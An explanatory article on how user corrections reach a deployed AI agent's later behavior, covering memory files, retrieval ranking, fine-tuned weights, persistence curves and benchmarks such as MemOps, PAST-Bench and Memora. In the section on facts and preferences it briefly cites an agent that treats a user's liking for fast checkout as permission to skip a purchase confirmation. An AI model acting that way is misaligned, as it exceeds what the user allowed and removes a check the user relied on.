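# How quickly and reliably user corrections change a deployed AI agent's later behavior

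## How a correction reaches an agent's later behavior

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and takes in each result before the next step. A correction is a message or edit in which the user indicates that something the agent did or believes is wrong and, usually, what is right. The agent typically apologizes and repairs its answer, but whether it behaves differently next week depends largely on software around the model that most users never look at.

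Suppose a coding agent working on a JavaScript project runs `npm install` to add a library, and the user objects that the repository uses pnpm. Both are package managers, programs that download the libraries a project depends on. Each keeps its own record of the exact versions, so a project that mixes them can end up with two records that disagree. The agent apologizes, deletes the npm record and reinstalls with pnpm. This is an ordinary correction, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of what a user might ask the agent to remember.

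### What a deployed agent consists of

The core of an agent is its model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, and they usually stay the same while people use the agent. The context is the text the model receives each time it runs, and it changes as the agent works. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, and the output of its commands. The context window limits the length of this text. The model acts on the world through functions called tools, such as a command line. Many agents also have a memory store, which holds text or records outside the model that software can copy into the context of later sessions.

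An agent's behavior can be written as p(output | c, θ), the probability of each possible output given the context c and the weights θ. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that experience can affect future behavior through either c or θ. A correction can therefore change what the agent does on a later occasion only if it changes the context or the weights on that occasion, whatever the agent replied at the time.

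During a session, which is one continuous conversation or task, the pnpm remark stays in c. The model receives it again at every step, so the agent can switch at once. When the session ends, c is discarded. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window, and most agents are designed to do the same. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual cycle as receiving a task, calling tools, answering and resetting. It adds that the reset is convenient for designers, who can then reason about safety one task at a time. But users have to repeat their corrections. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a security analyst who teaches an agent to check access policies before network settings and to loop over results that arrive in pages, then has to teach it both again the next day.

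A correction may be lost before the session ends. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, many agents compact it, replacing older turns with a summary. Anthropic warns that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear at that point.

### Facts, preferences, procedures and one-off fixes

A correction can update a fact or state a preference. A corrected fact, such as "I moved to Austin," replaces an older value and holds until the user moves again. According to Ding and colleagues, an agent reasons over a fact as evidence but applies a preference, such as "Shorter answers," as a standing instruction. A preference can therefore be applied too broadly. In their example, an agent comes to treat a user's liking for fast checkout, over many turns, as permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase.

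A correction such as "Run the tests before you commit" changes a procedure. It specifies an action and when to take it, and often a condition as well ("for enterprise clients"). Memory products have mostly focused on facts. Vahdat and Vaezipoor recorded corrections on tasks about one company, then tested agents on tasks about another. Agents complied 12–15% of the time with memory systems designed for facts, and 34–49% with two systems that learn procedures from past work. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's own system, which rewrites corrections as explicit rules and inserts them at the step where they apply, reached 95%. Because they built both the test and the system that scored highest, the gap between fact memory and procedure memory is more informative than the 95%.

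Some corrections, such as "cut that paragraph in half" or "no, the blue one", apply to a single output, and it is a mistake for the agent to keep them once that output is right. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for developers, gives the example of a user who chooses Python for one prototype, which does not imply a permanent preference for Python.

The pnpm remark is hard to classify among these because it is worded as a fact about a repository, but the user wants the agent to follow a procedure. Its scope (the users, projects and situations to which it applies) is that one repository. npm may be the right choice in the user's other projects, so an agent that stores "user prefers pnpm" has generalized too far.

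### From the remark to the changed behavior

A correction proves itself on a relevant occasion, a later situation in which it applies and the agent could follow or violate it. For the agent to use pnpm on such an occasion, the following normally has to happen:

1. The user flags the mistake.
2. The system recognizes the remark as a correction.
3. It writes something down.
4. It retires whatever the correction has made wrong.
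5. On the later occasion, it retrieves the right item.
6. The agent acts on it.

Each of these steps can fail while the others work. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for locating failures in a similar chain of writing, updating, retrieving and answering. A stage is faulty if its input contains the needed fact but its output does not, and the failure is attributed to the earliest faulty stage.

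Users often don't flag an agent's mistakes. They rerun the request or fix the command by hand, so the agent gets at most an indirect hint that something was wrong.

An agent can miss a correction that is phrased as a passing remark, such as Vahdat and Vaezipoor's example, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". Most versions of their system look for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", with a language model as a fallback. A correction like "We're on pnpm here" contains none of these three words, so detecting it may depend on the fallback.

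Claude Code can keep its own notes, called auto memory, and corrections are one of the four kinds it saves. The model decides what is worth saving and skips what it could work out from the code. If a user only says "we use pnpm", the model might not save it, because a pnpm project normally contains a pnpm version record. An explicit request to remember the correction removes this doubt.

Saving an exchange in which a user corrects an agent can help the agent on a later task, but it often isn't enough. In *StreamMemBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran agents with eight memory systems through a task, simulated feedback from a user, and then a related task. In 123 cases where the feedback was a correction, they ran the second task twice, once with the earlier exchange saved and once without. The agents succeeded 35.0% of the time with the exchange saved and 19.5% without it.

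A note can also be wrong from the start. "Use pnpm" without "in this repository" is a successful write of a damaged correction.

Memory retirement means deleting an outdated note, overwriting it or marking it as outdated. Suppose the agent's memory already holds a note from March, "install dependencies with npm". If the agent merely adds a new note with the correction, it will have two conflicting notes. Retracting the old claim in conversation is a weak substitute for changing the record. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), edits to the stored notes prevented more later failures than retractions in conversation did.

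Conclusions drawn from the old fact, such as a saved release checklist full of npm commands, are harder to find. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests this case with 462 questions asked after a source fact had been corrected. Accuracy was 0.907 while an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 0.996 once the experimenters removed it. Updates can also fail in other ways. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house. The agent's memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom and misdescribed the contents of a pot. One update corrected the room but kept the error about the pot, and a later update got the room wrong again. In one setup in *StaleBench* (2026), the model deleted too much, removing facts about entities that the new information did not concern.

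**Retrieval.** A similarity search can easily miss a saved correction when the next relevant request has almost nothing in common with it. For example, a note about package managers may apply to the request "add a date picker to the booking form". Liu and colleagues tested several systems, including MemOS, which with one underlying model repaired its answer after 77% of corrections but passed only 4% of the follow-up tasks. They inspected representative failures and found facts that were in the saved memories but that the search had not retrieved.

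An agent can retrieve a rule, repeat it in its plan and still break it when it acts. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the access–compliance gap. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory files as context rather than enforced configuration, and does not guarantee that the agent will follow them strictly.

Small failure rates compound across these steps. If each of the five steps after the user speaks succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would get through about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real steps are neither independent nor equally reliable. Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of failures in one small multimodal assistant by substituting a correct output at each stage and checking whether the final answer became correct. They could trace 394 of its 467 failures, of which 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and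 38% at the answer itself. The assistant answered questions about past conversations and images, so a coding agent's failures may well be distributed differently.

All of these look the same to the user, who sees only that the agent runs npm again. A user who isn't watching that command may see nothing. A silent failure is a correction that leaves later behavior unchanged without any sign of this to the user.

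### The three places where a correction can be kept

A system can store a correction in memory, in the ranking of what it retrieves, or in the model's weights. The choice affects correction latency (how long until behavior first reflects the correction) and persistence (how long the correction then holds without a reminder), and it determines who else gets the change.

**Stored memory** usually holds the correction, in a file or database record that people can read, edit and delete. The change can take effect in the next session that loads it. Who is affected depends on where the text is stored. Claude Code reads instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which people write. One in the repository reaches everyone who shares the code, one in a user's home directory covers that user's projects, and an organization can install one for all users of a machine. Auto memory applies only to one repository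 on one computer. If the pnpm correction is saved there, a colleague's agent will keep running npm, and the same user's agent on a second laptop may too. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses that an agent relying on external notes starts every session with the same frozen weights. The old habit can therefore return when the note fails to load.

**Retrieval ranking** matters once a store is too large to load whole. A retriever then selects items for the current task. It commonly compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and often combines this with a keyword search. Vahdat and Vaezipoor merge the two result lists with a standard formula in which an item's score is

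1/(60 + its rank by embedding) + 1/(60 + its rank by keyword).

An item ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, higher than the 0.0307 for an item ranked first in one list and tenth in the other. The formula doesn't account for an item's age or whether it is true. "This repository uses npm" and "this repository uses pnpm" are nearly the same sentence, so they will tend to rank next to each other.

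A reranker, a second component that reorders the retrieved items, can account for what the formula leaves out. One of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's earlier designs raises the score of items that match the current subject, the person asking, or a corrected document. This changes which items are selected and in what order, but not the stored text. A boost tied to one user's records affects that user from the next query on. If developers retrain the ranker instead, the change affects everyone whose searches use it, but only after a training run and a release. Even ranking an item first doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, notes that models tend to use information best near the beginning or end of a long context and worst in the middle.

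**Model weights** change through fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Users of a hosted model normally share one set of weights, so an update reaches all of them. Vahdat and Vaezipoor reject the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for personal corrections because it adjusts the model for a whole population. For example, one team's choice of pnpm shouldn't change the default for every other team.

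An adapter avoids that problem by adding a small set of trained weights to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In the common type, LoRA, training learns two thin matrices, B and A, for a weight matrix W, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32 (the shorter dimension of B and A), training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The operator can load the adapter for one deployment and leave the base model unchanged for the rest.

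The delay is usually the longest of the three, because someone has to assemble training data, run the training and check that nothing else broke. In principle it can be short. Mirtaheri and colleagues updated an adapter after every round of attempts at a task, but each round supplied sixteen attempts with graded outcomes, and a one-sentence correction about pnpm includes none. Once a correction is in the weights, it takes up no context and no retriever has to find it. It is also hard to remove, because, as Ding and colleagues observe, nobody can delete one fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a database. If the team later goes back to npm, fixing a memory file takes a minute, but the operator has to retrain the adapter or remove it along with everything else it learned.

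## Measuring how soon a correction takes effect and how long it lasts

An edited memory file, a retrained ranker and an adapter change behavior at different speeds, and the changes wear off differently. Comparing them requires definitions of when a correction takes effect and how long it lasts that fit all three. Checking whether a single correction about pnpm worked requires such definitions too.

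### Latency in clock time and in occasions

Correction latency can be measured in clock time, from the user's message to the first action that reflects it. It can also be measured in relevant occasions, by counting up to and including the first one the agent gets right. If a user tells an agent to install packages with pnpm instead of npm, the latency is one if the agent uses pnpm for the next install and three if it runs npm twice more before switching.

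Latency in days can differ a lot from latency in occasions. Suppose a user tells the agent on Monday to use pnpm instead of npm, and next adds a library on Thursday, when the agent uses pnpm. The latency is three days or one occasion, but almost all of the three days passed because the user had no library to add. The agent's note may have been ready within seconds. If the agent instead runs npm on Thursday and pnpm the following Tuesday, the latency is eight days or two occasions. Occasions are usually the better unit for a user, because the count minus one is the number of times the mistake came back.

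Clock time matters when occasions follow closely, as when several agents share a memory store and one of them acts moments after someone corrects another. Engineers can time storage separately, from the end of a write until a search returns the new item, but this delay is easy to mismeasure. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test that wrote 40 facts before any agent searched for them. The facts had long been searchable by then, so the measured delay would have reflected the queue in the test software. The experimenters therefore timed eight other facts one at a time, searching every 250 milliseconds once each write finished. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) schedules reads at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds after an update ends. Such measurements give only a lower bound on correction latency, since an item that a search can find has not yet changed what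 the agent does.

### The persistence curve

The best way to show persistence is to plot S(k) against k, where S(k) is the share of corrections that the agent follows on the k-th relevant occasion after the correction, with no reminder in between. S(1) is the share it follows at the first opportunity.

A stricter curve counts a correction at k only if the agent has followed it on every occasion up to k. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports such figures for an agent that repairs its own mistakes and saves a lesson from each. Of the repairs that worked once, 76.9% worked again on the second encounter with the task, and 67.3% worked on both the second and third. For an agent that retried without saving lessons, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. Since that agent still repeated more than half of its successes on the second encounter, a persistence figure means little without such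 a baseline. These were self-repairs, and user corrections may behave differently.

Some researchers summarize the curve as a half-life. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) defines the half-life of facts trained into a model's weights as the number of later training tasks after which accuracy first falls below half its starting value. Plain fine-tuning gave half-lives of one or two tasks, and the strongest combinations of methods gave 19 to 44.

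But a single number doesn't show the shape of the curve, which indicates the kind of failure. For example, an agent that complies at random 70% of the time can have the same average compliance as one that complies perfectly until it loses the correction, with a 5% chance of loss per occasion.

| Occasion k | Random agent: complies at k | Random agent: complies at every occasion up to k | Losing agent: complies at k |
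|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 34% | 86% |
| 7 | 70% | 8% | 70% |
| 20 | 70% | under 0.1% | 36% |

The two ways of counting give the same result for the losing agent, because it never recovers. A tester who looked only at the seventh occasion would find both agents at 70% and might conclude that they have the same problem. The tester could tell them apart by looking at the occasion after a violation, when the random agent complies 70% of the time and the losing agent never does. The random agent still has the correction and needs something to make it comply more reliably, such as a check that blocks npm commands, while the losing agent needs the correction restored.

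A relapse is a return to the old behavior after a correction has taken effect, so the relapse rate excludes corrections that never worked. *SecondChance* (2026) counts relapses within single tasks where agents try to recover from an error. On one set of function-calling tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected the error later undid the correction. Open-weight models produced ten of those 13 runs, and nine of the ten ended with the error back in place. On two other sets, 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 corrected runs relapsed. These counts depend on how often states are recorded, because *SecondChance* compares recorded states and would miss a relapse that reversed itself between two of them.

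Two further measures capture harm. The over-application rate is the share of occasions outside the correction's scope on which the agent applies it, for example by using pnpm in the user's npm projects. Damage to unrelated behavior is the drop in performance on tasks that have nothing to do with the correction. An agent that uses pnpm everywhere would have a perfect S(k), so a persistence curve published alone can hide over-application.

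### Corrections that never come up again

Many corrections get no second test. The user may never add another library, or the observation period may end first. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the correction lasted at least as long as it was observed, but how much longer is unknown.

In an example with 100 corrections, 60 come up again at least once, and the agent follows 48 of those, or 80%. Of the 48, 30 come up a second time, and the agent follows 27, or 90%. The standard way to account for corrections that don't come up again is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from medical statistics. It multiplies the rates at each step, counting only the corrections that came up at that step, and so estimates that 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% would be followed on both occasions. Dividing 27 by 100 would give 27%, which treats every untested correction as a failure. Counting every correction that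 hasn't visibly failed as a success would give 85%.

The estimate assumes that the untested corrections resemble the tested ones, but in deployment they may not. A correction about a year-end procedure rarely applies, and when it does, it may also be harder for a search to find. If a user gives up on the agent after a violation, all later occasions go unobserved. A reminder also ends an observation, since later compliance could be due to the reminder. If the team goes back to npm, the tester has to stop counting, because using pnpm is now the mistake.

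### Finding the step where corrections get lost

S(k) gives no indication of why the agent failed. For that, the steps between a remark and a changed action each need their own rate, measured only among the cases that passed the step before:

P(followed) = P(recognized) × P(stored | recognized) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

"Stored" here means that the system has both written the right thing and retired what it replaces. Suppose the system recognizes 90% of corrections like the pnpm remark, stores 95% of those correctly, retrieves 80% of the stored ones when they apply, and acts on 70% of what it retrieves. It then follows 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%, of corrections. Out of 1,000 corrections, it recognizes 900, stores 855, retrieves 684 and follows about 479. The rates can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each rate counts only the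 corrections that passed the earlier steps.

Perfect storage would raise the result only from 0.48 to 0.50. Raising the last rate from 0.70 to 0.90 would bring it to 0.62. Improving one rate can also lower another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar chain of four "gates" (preservation, access, utilization and effect). It points out that a bigger store can preserve more but make each item harder to retrieve, because more items compete. A team that improves one step should therefore remeasure the later ones.

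The formula leaves out cases where the agent does the right thing for some other reason. For example, an agent may notice the pnpm version record in the repository and use pnpm without any memory of the correction. If this happened in 20% of the 316 cases where the note failed to reach the agent, the observed rate would be 54% instead of 48%, and the tester would wrongly attribute the extra successes to memory.

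Of the four steps, recognition and storage normally happen once per correction, while retrieval and action happen again on each occasion. In the example, 14.5% of corrections are never stored, so they fail every time. The rest succeed on each occasion with probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. S(k) is therefore 0.48 for every k, the same result as for an agent that follows every correction at random 48% of the time. Repeating a correction might help if it was never stored, but the others are already in the store.

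### A test protocol

The following order keeps the main explanations for a change in behavior apart:

1. Measure the behavior before the correction. If the agent already uses pnpm in eight of ten installs, the correction has little room to show an effect.
2. Correct the agent once, in ordinary words.
3. End the session, so that the conversation is no longer in context.
4. Probe without a reminder, in new wording and on new tasks. "Add a date picker to the booking form" is a better probe than "which package manager do we use?"
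5. Freeze the learned state during the probes, as in the *TellOnce* experiments, so that the agent can't learn from one probe how to pass the next.
6. Give the same probes to a copy of the agent whose memory the tester has wiped.
7. Include occasions where the correction should not apply.
8. Repeat at set intervals, with ordinary work in between.

Step 2 matters because the number of corrections changes the result. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, two turns of editing an agent's notes cut the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent framework and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. About three quarters of the unwanted claims were still in the notes afterwards. Someone who inspected only the notes would have judged the correction mostly a failure, which is a good reason to test the agent's behavior as well.

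For step 3, the tester has to control the conversation history separately from the memory. In *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, the benchmark determines when the history disappears, and the agent's own strategy determines when it reads or writes memory. *HEAMS* also logs the memory operations and what the model had in context, the information needed to estimate the four rates above.

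The wording in step 4 can vary. *STALE* (2026), for example, distinguishes between recognizing that old information is outdated, resisting a question that assumes it is still true, and acting on the new state unprompted.

The comparison in step 6 subtracts the agent's performance without accumulated memory from its performance with it, keeping the model, tools and task the same. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes this as ΔP = P(stateful) − P(reset). This comparison is probably the most tempting part of the protocol to skip, because the corrected agent's score looks like a result by itself.

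In step 8, time and intervening work are separate factors. A note can still work perfectly after a month untouched, then fail within an afternoon after the agent saves fifty similar notes. The same paper recommends recording both the delay and the amount of interference, then dividing the agent's later gain over the wiped copy by its initial gain. If memory raised pnpm use by 50 percentage points on the first day and by 30 after a month and 200 new notes, the agent has retained 60% of the gain. The ratio makes sense only when the initial gain was positive. This measurement is compatible with the frozen state in step 5 because a tester can let the live agent keep working and run each round of probes on a fresh copy.

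### What a small sample permits

An agent that passes 20 probes without a violation could still be violating the correction on one occasion in seven, at 95% confidence. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in 20 independent probes is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.14. After n clean probes, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 clean probes, which is more package installs than most users will ever watch an agent perform, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

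Rates in the middle are no easier to estimate precisely. If the agent complies in 14 of 20 probes, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the correction might barely work or might work well enough for most people to accept.

The conclusions a test supports also depend on how its 20 probes are divided among corrections. Twenty installs in one repository show how well this agent follows this correction, while one probe for each of 20 different corrections provides some evidence about the system. Four probes for each of five corrections fall in between, and they amount to fewer than 20 independent observations because probes of the same correction tend to succeed or fail together.

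### What MemOps, PAST-Bench and Memora measure

**MemOps** (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model still applies a correction when a lot of other text surrounds it. It uses 403 generated conversations in which a user states, corrects or withdraws information, or hints at a preference. It asks 2,006 questions about these conversations, each in two settings. In the first, the model sees the relevant conversation, averaging about 2,600 tokens (words or parts of words), directly before the question. In the second, pieces of that conversation are scattered through unrelated chat averaging about 61,000 tokens. Besides accuracy, MemOps measures the stale-value rate, which is how often an answer uses the old value after an update.

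Retrieving larger pieces of the history gave much better results. With GPT-4.1-mini, retrieving whole sessions led to correct answers on 82.1% of questions about updates, compared with 51.9% for single turns. The stale-value rates, over all applicable questions, were 4.2% and 13.6%, respectively. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to lost context, which is plausible because "actually, make that 5 pm" can't be understood without the turn it corrects. Temp-LoRA, a method that trains the history into the model's parameters, did worst, with 25.0% on updates and a stale-value rate of 23.8%. Among dedicated memory products, MemOS got 80.2% on updates and Mem0 got 51.0%, but Zhiyu Li, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, also helped develop MemOS.

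A low stale-value rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model remembers the correction, since a model that has lost track of both values won't repeat the old one. With a longer history, GPT-4o reused old values less often (1.6%, down from 4.5%), but its overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 79.4%. Accuracy fell most on questions about how a piece of information had changed step by step, where GPT-4o went from 86.6% to 39.0%. These figures depend on a single model as judge, and Hao and colleagues suspect that unstable judging caused one odd result, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the longer history.

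Most MemOps questions test what a system can report. The questions closest to testing behavior require the system to apply the current information, for example to fill in a form. Mem0 scored 38.2% on these, compared with 71.5% on questions that required identifying which piece of information a remark concerned.

**PAST-Bench** (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to the protocol above, with 204 tasks in 26 families. The agent starts every task in a fresh session, and earlier tasks in a family supply something that later ones need. Seven of the families, with 51 tasks, concern updates such as a corrected fact, a changed rule or an expired exception. Each evaluation task runs twice under the same prompt and settings, once with access to what the agent saved earlier and once without. Control tasks check for shortcuts, misleading look-alikes and reuse of outdated notes.

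In one family, an earlier session corrects the date of a release freeze from June 14 to June 16. A later task requires the corrected date but doesn't restate it. An agent built on Hermes, an open framework for personal agents, said it could not find a date and told the user to ask the rollout owners. A modified version, Hermes+, which stores the current value together with the one it replaces, answered June 16.

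With Hermes, saved state raised the update score for all seven models tested, by 0.12 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, it lowered the score on the fact-correction family by 0.08. Tasks give partial credit, so scores were already around 0.5 without saved state, and an update score of 0.62 doesn't mean that the agent followed 62% of corrections.

Xue and colleagues also show that a small gain can easily be noise. Over three runs each with MiniMax-M2.7, the overall benefit of saved state was 0.13 ± 0.04 for Hermes and 0.15 ± 0.06 for Hermes+ (± standard deviation between runs). The 0.02 improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, and they don't call it a stable gain. On updates, the benefit was 0.12 for Hermes and 0.24 for Hermes+, but the standard deviation also rose from 0.01 to 0.09. If the runs are treated as independent, this difference is a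 little over twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive with only six runs.

One of the benchmark's measures, "retention horizon", divides the score on far evaluation tasks by the score on near ones. "Far" here means in a different subject area, so the measure doesn't show how long a correction lasts.

**Memora** has the longest simulated time span of the three. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten users over a week, a month and a quarter, with averages of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per user. They score answers with a formula called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy:

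FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. If an answer should mention pnpm and avoid npm but recommends both, MPA is 1, FAA is 0, λ is 0.5, and the score is 0.5. With three current facts and one outdated fact, an answer containing all four would score 0.75. This scoring is reasonable for a written summary but lenient for an action, because running the old command once may do all the damage.

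In the six memory systems tested, the average penalty for outdated information grew with the length of the history, from 18.2 points for a week to 29.5 for a quarter, out of a possible 300 over three kinds of task. For language models that read as much of the history as fit, the penalty shrank from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute the decrease to relevant information dropping out of the context window. GPT-4o's stale-value rate can mislead in the same way. In a manual check of 25 wrong recommendations, 16 came from an outdated preference that the system had kept using.

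Memora's weekly, monthly and quarterly scores don't show how long a given correction lasts, because the benchmark doesn't follow one correction from the first week to the last. The quarterly histories also contain about eleven times as many additions, updates and deletions as the weekly ones (1,171 against 103), so delay and interference rise together. Memora also doesn't isolate the retrieval step. *StaleBench* tests that step by checking whether a search returns the current value when the store holds both the old and the new one. A search that returns both leaves the agent with a mix of current and outdated values, called contamination.

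All three benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the absolute scores are probably lower than today's systems would get. Comparisons in which only the memory changes should hold up better.

### Does anyone measure time to effect?

MemOps, PAST-Bench and Memora report scores at chosen test points, but not how long a correction takes to change behavior. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes suitable measures, including the delay before an agent detects a change, the number of steps it needs to recover and how long it keeps making errors based on outdated information. Some other experiments give results occasion by occasion. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) plots the difference between agents with and without memory over 20 sessions, although its curves show the effect of accumulating user preferences rather than of a single correction.

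*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) measures how many rounds agents take to recover after a change in customer preferences. The agents compete for simulated customers, and partway through, half of the customers change what they care about. The agents aren't told and have to infer the change from lost sales. The best models recovered fully within 10 to 15 rounds, and the worst stayed at least 20% down. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had improved fastest before the change, were among the worst at adapting, losing about 19 points on average. How quickly an agent first learns something may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it will adjust to a correction.

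*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) comes closest to measuring how soon explicit corrections take effect. It had agents attempt 97 banking requests from simulated customers four times each, in a new conversation every time. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and could save a rule for later attempts. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on 9 requests in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23. Without memory, it succeeded on about 6 in each round. With Claude Sonnet 5 and memory, successes rose from 26 in the first round to 48 in the fourth.

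For Mistral Large, the largest jump came on the next occasion, which suggests a latency of one for many of the corrections that worked. The model never solved 65 of the 97 requests, even with a correction after every failure, so their latency is censored at more than three occasions.

Tablan and colleagues also report a hold rate, the probability that an agent which succeeds on one attempt succeeds on the next. It was 0.65 for Mistral Large and 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 scored 0.70 without any memory, because some requests are easy for it every time. Memory accounts for the remaining 0.13 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.26).

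A common reliability score would not have shown the learning, because it counts a request as a success only if the agent succeeds on all four attempts. An agent that fails once, takes the correction and never errs again therefore scores zero. Mistral Large scored 3.1% on this measure both with corrections and with no memory. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once. Four attempts are also too few to distinguish an agent that complies at random from one that gradually loses its corrections.

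## Deciding whether a correction should last and where it applies

It makes sense to measure how long a correction lasts only if it should last, and many shouldn't. When a user writes "we're on pnpm here", an agent can apply the correction only to the current command, follow it until the session ends, store it for later sessions, or ask what the user meant. An agent that stores it must also decide where it applies, because a rule to use pnpm everywhere would be wrong in repositories that use another package manager.

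### How systems recognize corrections

Deciding whether a correction should last is easy when the user gives an explicit command. Users of the code editor Visual Studio Code can ask its agent to remember something, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Many corrections are less direct and come as a complaint in the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these complaints into four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer was wrong, points out the error and gives the correction, or asks for something that was missing.

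Researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback, including praise, and had GPT-4o-mini do the same. The model found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69.2%. Newer models should do better, but people find the task hard too. When two of the researchers labeled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact category was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Misreading users' reactions matters even more when developers use them as training data.

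Coding agents get some extra signals, such as interruptions. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. The second message looks like a new request, and only the interruption shows that it is a correction.

Users may also change a requirement without saying so. In an example from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026), a user plans a trip with a spouse and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user may have changed the plan or forgotten the children, and the agent can't tell which without asking. Sixteen models pointed out such conflicts in 19.8% of their replies on average, and the best did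 so in 31.7%. When the experimenters asked them directly to classify the message, the average rose only to 25.0%. The models mostly treated the conflicting request as a normal continuation.

Corrections are easiest to miss when users make them by editing the agent's output. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions but could count a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They could not count problems that led developers to silently reject the output or repair the code by hand, and they suspect that many of these were minor coding errors. A system that compares its own files with the user's later versions could catch some of these edits. But if a user changes `npm install` to `pnpm install` in a script, the system still can't tell from the edit whether the user wants `pnpm` only in that script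 or in other work too.

The opposite error is to save something the user never meant. The labeling rules of *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, forbid storing the literal content of jokes, sarcasm and venting, so "my boss is a vampire" must not be stored as a fact about the boss. The same rules treat explicit statements and requests as strong candidates for storage, even if the user makes them only once.

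### What an agent can learn from "that's wrong"

A complaint that doesn't include the right answer gives the agent much less to store. Tablan and colleagues measured the difference in their banking experiment by comparing agents that received the correct sequence of actions after each failure with one that was told only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, that agent's notes could record only what to avoid, not what would have worked.

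Over all four attempts, Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of requests without memory, 10.3% with only the verdict and 17.0% with the correct actions. The verdict raised success by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), and the correct actions raised it by another 6.7 (2.3 to 11.1). Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with the correct actions. Tablan and colleagues skipped the verdict-only condition for Sonnet 5 because of its cost, so they compared the two kinds of feedback on only one model.

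The difference is largest on the 84 requests that Mistral Large never solved without memory. The agent solved 22 of them at least once when it received the correct actions, but only 5 when it received just the verdict. The verdict-only agent repeated its successes on the next attempt more often (88% of the time, compared with 65%), probably because the requests it solved were easier. The agent without memory had also solved 11 of the 16 requests that the verdict-only agent ever solved, compared with 10 of the 32 ever solved by the agent that received the correct actions.

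So when a user says only that something is wrong, asking what would have been right may well be worth the interruption. A real user's answer would usually be less useful than the feedback in this experiment, which was always accurate and listed every step. Tablan and colleagues also blocked all writes to memory until the conversation ended, so that the agent couldn't confidently save a mistake halfway through.

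### This reply, this project, this user or everyone

In other products, as in Claude Code, where a note applies often depends on where it is saved. Visual Studio Code has separate local memories for the session, the repository and the user. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stored information only by repository until May 2026, when *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced preferences that apply to one user's work across all repositories without affecting anyone else. Such preferences are useful for commit style, but the pnpm correction still belongs with the repository, where it also applies to colleagues' work.

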